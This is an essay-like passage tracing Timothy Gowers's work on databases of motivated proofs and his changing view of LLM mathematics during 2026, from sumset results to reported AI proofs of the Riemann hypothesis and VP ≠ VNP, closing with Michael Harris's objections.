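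1. Polynomials are continuous and so is exp, so f, which applies one after the other, is continuous too. A mathematician would notice this almost without thinking.
2. The goal is to show that a function takes a particular value somewhere. The intermediate-value theorem has a conclusion of just this form: if a continuous function is below 1 at one point and above 1 at another, it equals 1 somewhere in between. The theorem comes naturally to mind, so the user adds it to the available hypotheses.
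3. Reasoning backwards from the theorem, the user now needs points a and b with f(a) < 1 < f(b). Both can be metavariables for the time being.
4. Since exp(t) is less than 1 when t is negative and greater than 1 when t is positive, it is enough to have p(a) < 0 < p(b).
5. A polynomial of odd degree is negative far out in one direction and positive far out in the other. This is another obvious library result, and it provides a and b.

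Gowers's rule of thumb is that a library extraction counts as obvious if it is among ChatGPT's first suggestions in reply to a prompt that doesn't give the answer away. For example, he told ChatGPT that he had a function from the reals to the reals and wanted to prove that it took the value 1, and he asked which results might help. Its second suggestion was the intermediate-value theorem, although he had not mentioned that the function was continuous. He would use the same test to judge which example is the simplest.

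This is a practical way around a problem that had troubled the group for years, which was that nobody had managed to write down what makes a step obvious. In effect, Gowers left that part to machine learning, at least for now. One drawback is that the standard changes with the model. A result that one year's model would never suggest may be the next model's first suggestion, so a step that uses it would go from a rabbit out of a hat to an obvious move. Gowers recognised that an LLM might occasionally make a very non-obvious suggestion that happened to work. He planned to pay moderators to look out for such cases, and for proofs too routine to be worth including.

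### The platform and the database

Gowers's second definition of a structured motivated proof is one that a person can produce on a point-and-click interface where "the user cannot type in data". The user can select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. A user who needs an object x with a certain property can't enter a formula for it and has to generate it from what is already there, which shows where x came from.

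In the 2025 prototype, an LLM read a structured description of the variables, hypotheses and goals, and carried out the moves. Nothing checked the proofs formally. This did not worry Gowers, because a person would be there throughout to catch mistakes, and he thought the looser format might capture ordinary mathematical language better. He intended to hand the most mechanical moves over to conventional code. The prototype could handle only one proof state at a time, so users could not yet generalize or specialize.

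Renaissance Philanthropy's *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs* says that, in a parallel part of the project, the team will program its moves as Lean tactics, which are commands that carry out steps of a proof, and build a second database in Lean. Members of the group were also still writing their own programs. Anand Rao Tadipatri had worked with colleagues on one that generalizes proofs automatically, and Jacob Loader was studying how to find objects by using counterexamples to correct earlier attempts.

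Gowers hoped to turn the work into something like a game, perhaps with prizes for proofs containing steps that look especially hard to motivate. One of his examples is the solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain finite geometry with no three on a line. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt solved it using polynomials in a way that seems like magic. The idea came from an earlier paper by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, where it simply appears in the first lemma, after a remark in the introduction that the paper uses the polynomial method.

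The money came from the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs and the trading firm XTX Markets supports. Gowers describes it as a $9 million fund, and his group's was one of 29 successful proposals. He wanted the interface to be ready by the end of 2025 and the database to have around 1,000 entries by September 2027, a target he called "quite ambitious".

The platform has taken longer than Gowers planned. In his talk *Towards a database of motivated proofs* on 31 March 2026, he gave a live demonstration of a working prototype built mainly by Tadipatri. He described it as very preliminary and lacking many of the features it would need. He had promised a blog post explaining the moves in more detail. The four later posts that *Gowers's Weblog* lists up to 12 August 2026 are on other subjects, and none has a title announcing a public platform.

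### Does training on finished proofs lead to guess and check?

Gowers's argument is strongest for a model that only imitates text. The text it is trained on contains the lemmas that worked and hardly any that failed, so it offers little evidence of how mathematicians respond to failure. But developers also train models by rewarding them for solving problems, which makes the models' own attempts a second source of data. AlphaProof improved by learning from proofs it had found itself. When it was stuck on an Olympiad problem, it worked on many variations of that problem, much as a mathematician might ask a related question. Google DeepMind did not need a library of motivated proofs to teach it to do this.

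Rewarding a model for solutions doesn't necessarily stop it from guessing and checking, however. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can make 100 independent guesses at an object and earns the same reward if any of them works. The reward then does little to favor a more direct route that takes two guesses over one that takes ninety.

| Chance that a single guess works | Chance of a reward within 100 guesses |
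|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% |
| 1 in 2 | practically 100% |

While a problem is hard for the model, better guesses greatly increase the reward, so training strongly favours the reasoning that produces them. Once one guess in ten works, further improvement adds almost no reward. AlphaProof's developers restored the incentive by training it on harder problems. Whether a model learns to think before guessing therefore depends on the problems and rewards as well as the proofs it was trained on.

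Gowers paid more attention to rewards in August 2026. He still doubted that models could learn which directions are fruitful from tidied-up proofs, but he noted that human mathematicians don't see much of one another's thinking either, and learn a lot by doing mathematics. He suggested penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends or for taking an answer from the literature. This would address the weakness directly, without anyone having to write a database. He also proposed giving carefully designed problems to weaker models that had seen less of the mathematical literature, to see whether the ones they solve have anything in common. Such an experiment would be better evidence than his 2025 impression that LLMs were reusing standard techniques.

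Relying on guess and check also doesn't necessarily lead to a plateau. As with chained searches, a system that only guesses well may be able to find a long proof if it can test each lemma before building on it. Research problems often seem not to allow such tests, but a problem being difficult for experts doesn't show that the tests are impossible.

A thousand entries would be a very small training set compared with the roughly one million problems that AlphaProof's developers translated into Lean. The moves might be more useful than the examples, because they could supply the short list of options that machine learning would choose from in Gowers's 2022 proposal.

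## How the results of 2026 changed Gowers's position

Gowers's blog posts record several changes in his view of LLMs during 2026. In May he was still finding out what they could do with modest research questions. By September he had accepted that they could prove interesting theorems without any of the insights his group had gathered.

### A thesis chapter in two hours

*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, May 2026) describes an experiment with questions from a paper by the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson. Papers that introduce a new quantity often raise more questions than their authors have time to think about, so Gowers expected some of these not to be very hard.

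The questions concern sumsets. The sumset of a set A of whole numbers contains every sum of two members of A, including a member added to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has five such sums (0 to 4), while {0, 1, 3} has six (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). A set of k numbers has between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 sums, and every size in between occurs. Nathanson asked how large the numbers in A have to be to get all these sizes. He had shown that numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 are enough, and wanted to know whether a smaller range would do.

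ChatGPT replaced this bound with one that grows like k². For k = 20, 2ᵏ − 1 is more than a million, while k² is 400. Apart from a constant factor, no better bound is possible, because sums of two numbers up to N lie between 0 and 2N, and k(k + 1)/2 different sums fit in that range only if N is at least about k²/4. ChatGPT's construction combines an arithmetic progression, which has few different sums, with a Sidon set, in which all the sums are different. Gowers thought that Nathanson's proof, once unravelled, used much the same construction, with powers of 2 as the Sidon set. ChatGPT used a more compact Sidon set of a known kind.

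Gowers then asked about sums of h members instead of two. This is harder, mainly because sets with the required numbers of sums are much more complicated to construct. Some numbers of sums between the smallest and the largest never occur, but Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already worked out which ones do when k is large enough. The sets he built contained exponentially large numbers, and ChatGPT improved on them in two stages.

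| Problem | Old bound on the numbers needed | New bound | Time to find | Time to write up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two | 2ᵏ − 1 | Of order k² | 17 min 5 s | 2 min 23 s |
| Sums of h, first stage | Exponential in k | Exponential in k^α, for any α above ½ | 16 min 41 s | 47 min 39 s |
| Sums of h, second stage | Exponential in k^α | Polynomial in k | 13 min 33 s, plus 9 min 12 s of checking | 31 min 40 s |

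Gowers wrote that his own mathematical input was zero and that he did nothing clever with the prompts. He checked the argument for sums of two himself and sent the later work to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. But ChatGPT did have some expert direction, because Rajagopal asked it, through Gowers, whether sets of much smaller numbers could imitate certain sets in his proof. Rajagopal had no idea if this was possible, but knowing what to ask was part of the research.

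The sets he wanted to imitate were geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64. Four copies of any term add up to the next term, and these coincidences reduce the number of different sums by a controlled amount. The trouble is that the terms grow exponentially. ChatGPT's solution has three steps:

1. Choose numbers u₁, u₂, … of only polynomial size, such that no two short sums of them are equal unless they contain the same numbers.
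2. Add 4u₁, 4u₂, … to the set.
3. Four copies of u₁ now add up to 4u₁, and likewise for the others. The set has about half as many of these coincidences as a geometric series of the same length, and few others, which is enough for Rajagopal's proof to work.

Rajagopal considered the first improvement a routine modification of his work. He called the idea behind the second "original and clever" and said he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two of thought. As far as he could tell, it was completely new. The editorial introduction to his paper, *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*, similarly says that ChatGPT made heavy use of his ideas and added some of its own. The bound is still far from exact. For sums of three it is about k²⁷⁰, while the best known lower bound is about k³.

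Gowers judged the result to be at the level of a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD. It did not quite contradict the plateau he had forecast in 2025, because he had expected LLMs to find relatively easy arguments that experts had missed, and he had looked for questions of that kind. But he described the change in his assessment as fairly large.

By July Gowers had also revised his view of his own project. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (Gowers, July 2026) he reported that GPT 5.6 Pro had twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he liked and had thought hard about. One of his main motives for working on theorem proving had been to extend the range of problems a computer could solve. "That ship has sailed now, and that saddens me," he wrote. He still saw value in the group's work but admitted it had become "a tougher sell".

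### Why "counterexamples" was the wrong answer

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which group theorists had long sought. Another concerned a Ramsey number, the smallest number of points that guarantees a single-coloured triangle when every link between them is given one of k colours. It showed that this number grows faster than exponentially as k increases. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

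Gowers noticed that nearly all the most famous successes of LLMs were counterexamples, which are objects that show a general claim to be false. He considered whether LLMs might be especially good at finding them, and gave several reasons to doubt it.

The logical form of a statement doesn't settle whether its proof is a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this means that a number N exists beyond which there are no exceptions, but mathematicians wouldn't describe Vinogradov's result as finding an N, because the difficulty lies in finding the three primes. A 1981 theorem of Gluskin has nearly the same form, but it counts as an example because the hard part is finding two geometric spaces that are unusually unlike each other.

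Ordinary proofs also depend on finding objects. To prove that every object with property P has property Q, a mathematician may look for a third property that follows from P and implies Q. An LLM that is good at finding objects ought to be good at this too. Whether an example counts as a counterexample also depends on what people expected. Gowers had once worked on the Ramsey problem and had weakly expected the answer that OpenAI's model found, so for him it was an example rather than a counterexample.

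His alternative explanation was that LLMs combine very broad knowledge with the speed to make many attempts. If so, they would do best on problems where the right method is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. He based this partly on the reactions of experts who were at first amazed by a solution, then decided that a suitable specialist could have found it quite easily with a small hint. This evidence is suggestive, but hindsight makes many human proofs look easy too.

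Based on this explanation, Gowers also expected LLMs to do well at finding examples by checking standard objects, choosing an object at random, or building one piece by piece to meet a list of easy conditions. He was less sure about three other methods: using metavariables, trying to prove the opposite to see what goes wrong, and correcting a failed guess after working out why it failed. Each of these requires the solver to judge whether an approach is making progress. They are also close to what his own group had been studying.

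### A nose for promising directions

Gowers called this kind of judgement "nose". It lets a mathematician prune a search tree that would be too large even for a fast computer. His conversations with GPT 5.6 Pro gave him the impression that LLMs did not quite have it yet. The model often proposed an approach that sounded promising until he thought about it carefully, or reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. He found this less encouraging after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

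He argued that training might not give LLMs a nose for promising ideas, both because published proofs leave out the false starts, which was an old problem, and because a system that can search much more widely has less need to learn to prune its search. He thought LLMs would probably acquire such a nose, perhaps within a year or two, but that this hurdle might be harder than earlier ones.

Gowers noted that it is difficult to tell whether an LLM came up with an apparently deep idea itself, because the idea may come from a paper already in the literature. He therefore proposed an experiment with weaker models shielded from the literature. He also proposed a penalty for dead ends, which would show whether different rewards lead a model to solve different kinds of problem.

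His last test was a proof that would surprise him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did. That solution greatly improved on the previous bounds, used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and quickly led to more work as people found other uses for the method. The proof should also be hard to find by accident and come to seem natural in hindsight. This standard is demanding and partly personal, but it allows the proof to build on earlier ideas, since the cap-set solution itself drew on an earlier paper.

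### Swallowing the bitter lesson

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede describe in *After Math* (2026) how the announcement started a debate about how much of the work was human. Nine days after the announcement, Gowers published *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), in which he stated his concession most plainly.

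Gowers's group had tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by understanding how people prove them. LLMs could now "clearly" prove such theorems without the group's insights, so one of the main motivations for the work had disappeared. "We have had to swallow the bitter lesson," he wrote, referring to Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation eventually work best. The group had always known this might happen, but the speed surprised them.

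Gowers's concession is about what LLMs can prove, so it is compatible with his August doubts about how they prove it. Sutton never argued that the winning method would be elegant or resemble human thought. An LLM could make thousands of attempts that no mathematician would bother with and still prove more theorems than a human-style program.

Gowers still thought that understanding how people find proofs was a very interesting and valuable intellectual exercise, even if LLMs could serve as black boxes. He left his reasons for another blog post, which does not seem to have appeared by early December. He also still saw value in working on problems without managing to solve them. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by listing the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. He got nowhere with the theorem, but when his teachers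 reached the subject years later, he understood it much better.

He also disclosed his connections with OpenAI. He has contacts in its mathematics group and has had access to some models before release, typically by a few days. He gets free access to the Pro versions afterwards, but OpenAI has never paid him. He pointed out that his own research gave him more reason to be against AI than for it.

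### The flood

In August, Gowers reasoned that if LLMs were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, they would be producing far more results, given their speed. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, by Retraction Watch's count, with solutions or progress on 372 problems.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*. The model made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it tried, or roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which supports Gowers's view that finding counterexamples was never a particular strength of the models.

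The release removed Gowers's evidence that LLMs were not yet better than people at everything, but it did not prove that they were. A system could produce many results by being fast and very good at some kinds of problem. The model made no reported progress on about nine problems in ten. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, wrote that the papers made little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. But Calegari also quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who works on percolation, as saying that the release included claimed proofs of every major open problem Duminil-Copin had ever mentioned in public.

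The release gives less evidence about whether the model has a nose for promising ideas. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. That counts against the cruder versions of the theory that the model succeeds by making many attempts. But a model can write millions of words in three hours, and OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether it went almost straight to the solution or tried hundreds of bad ideas first.

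Mathematicians found new ideas in the solutions, often mixed with borrowed ones. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own tricks in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The reuse of his trick fits Gowers's point about broad knowledge, though seeing that it applied to both problems was itself an achievement. Calegari called the papers atrociously written but found "tremendous ideas" in them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also wrote of clever new ideas that mathematicians had yet to understand.

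The result that surprised people most was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians knew that the zeros were less than ½ away from the line, but could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to that distance. The model proved that none is more than ⅜ away. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". In the Straits Times article *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), the number theorist Alex Kontorovich said that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal.

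### Theorems, and one very long proof

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's LLM, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checkers.

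Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by the same formula as the better-known determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. A computer can find the determinant quickly, but any method of finding the permanent built from additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

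Both results are theorems in the sense Gowers had in mind. One covers every zero of a function and the other every possible method of calculation, so neither is proved just by exhibiting a clever object. In August he had observed that the strongest theorems LLMs had proved were mostly not on the level of their strongest counterexamples, but that was no longer true.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes the method. It is based on Stepanov's argument, which settles a version of the hypothesis in a different number system. That argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are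 operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain was to have √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, and Alpöge expected this suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge contributed a good deal. He had the idea of combining two techniques from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to use them, after which, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He is describing his employer's product, but he is one of the few people who watched the proof develop.

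The proof comes close to meeting the cap-set test. It went far beyond all earlier bounds and astonished the expert nearest to it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, the move by a Go program in 2016 that no professional had expected. A flurry of further work also followed, much of it by machines. Alpöge's timeline runs from a result in OpenAI's October release to the generalised Riemann hypothesis in under six weeks.

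Nobody can say whether the method will come to seem beautiful and natural in hindsight until mathematicians have reconstructed its ideas for themselves. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects this to take years. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he himself called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages. Gowers's experiment with models shielded from the literature is even further off, since Alpöge was struck by how much existing number theory the argument brought together.

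De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it and gain insight from it. By that definition, even a perfect Lean file isn't a proof. It seems better to say that the theorem is proved but people do not yet understand why it is true.

### Harris's objection

The number theorist Michael Harris had objected to Gowers's picture of the future well before these results. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), written that summer for his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, he says that Gowers has been developing a vision of "mathematics without mathematicians" since 1999. Harris grants that the vision does not make Gowers particularly happy. He also grants that, strictly speaking, Gowers predicted mathematicians who would learn to use theorem-proving machines and look for interesting applications,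 but he considers this equivalent to mathematics without mathematicians.

Harris sees mathematics as a human practice, so mathematics without people makes no sense to him. He also complains that people discuss AI as a force of nature rather than as the result of decisions by a very small number of rich and powerful people. He rejects Gowers's suggestion that an AI could be the author of a theorem, because an author must intend to be one. He wrote that if a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author.

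The November proof does not refute any of this, because Harris was not predicting what machines would be unable to prove. His complaint about forces of nature applies most directly to the end of Gowers's July post, where Gowers says he would have preferred slower progress but sees no practical way to slow it down. Gowers and Harris agree more about the human side of mathematics than Harris suggests. In the same post, Gowers asks what would happen if a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but he thinks it would take decades before anyone knew what to do with them. His main worry about AI is that it could have the same effect more gradually, if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts.
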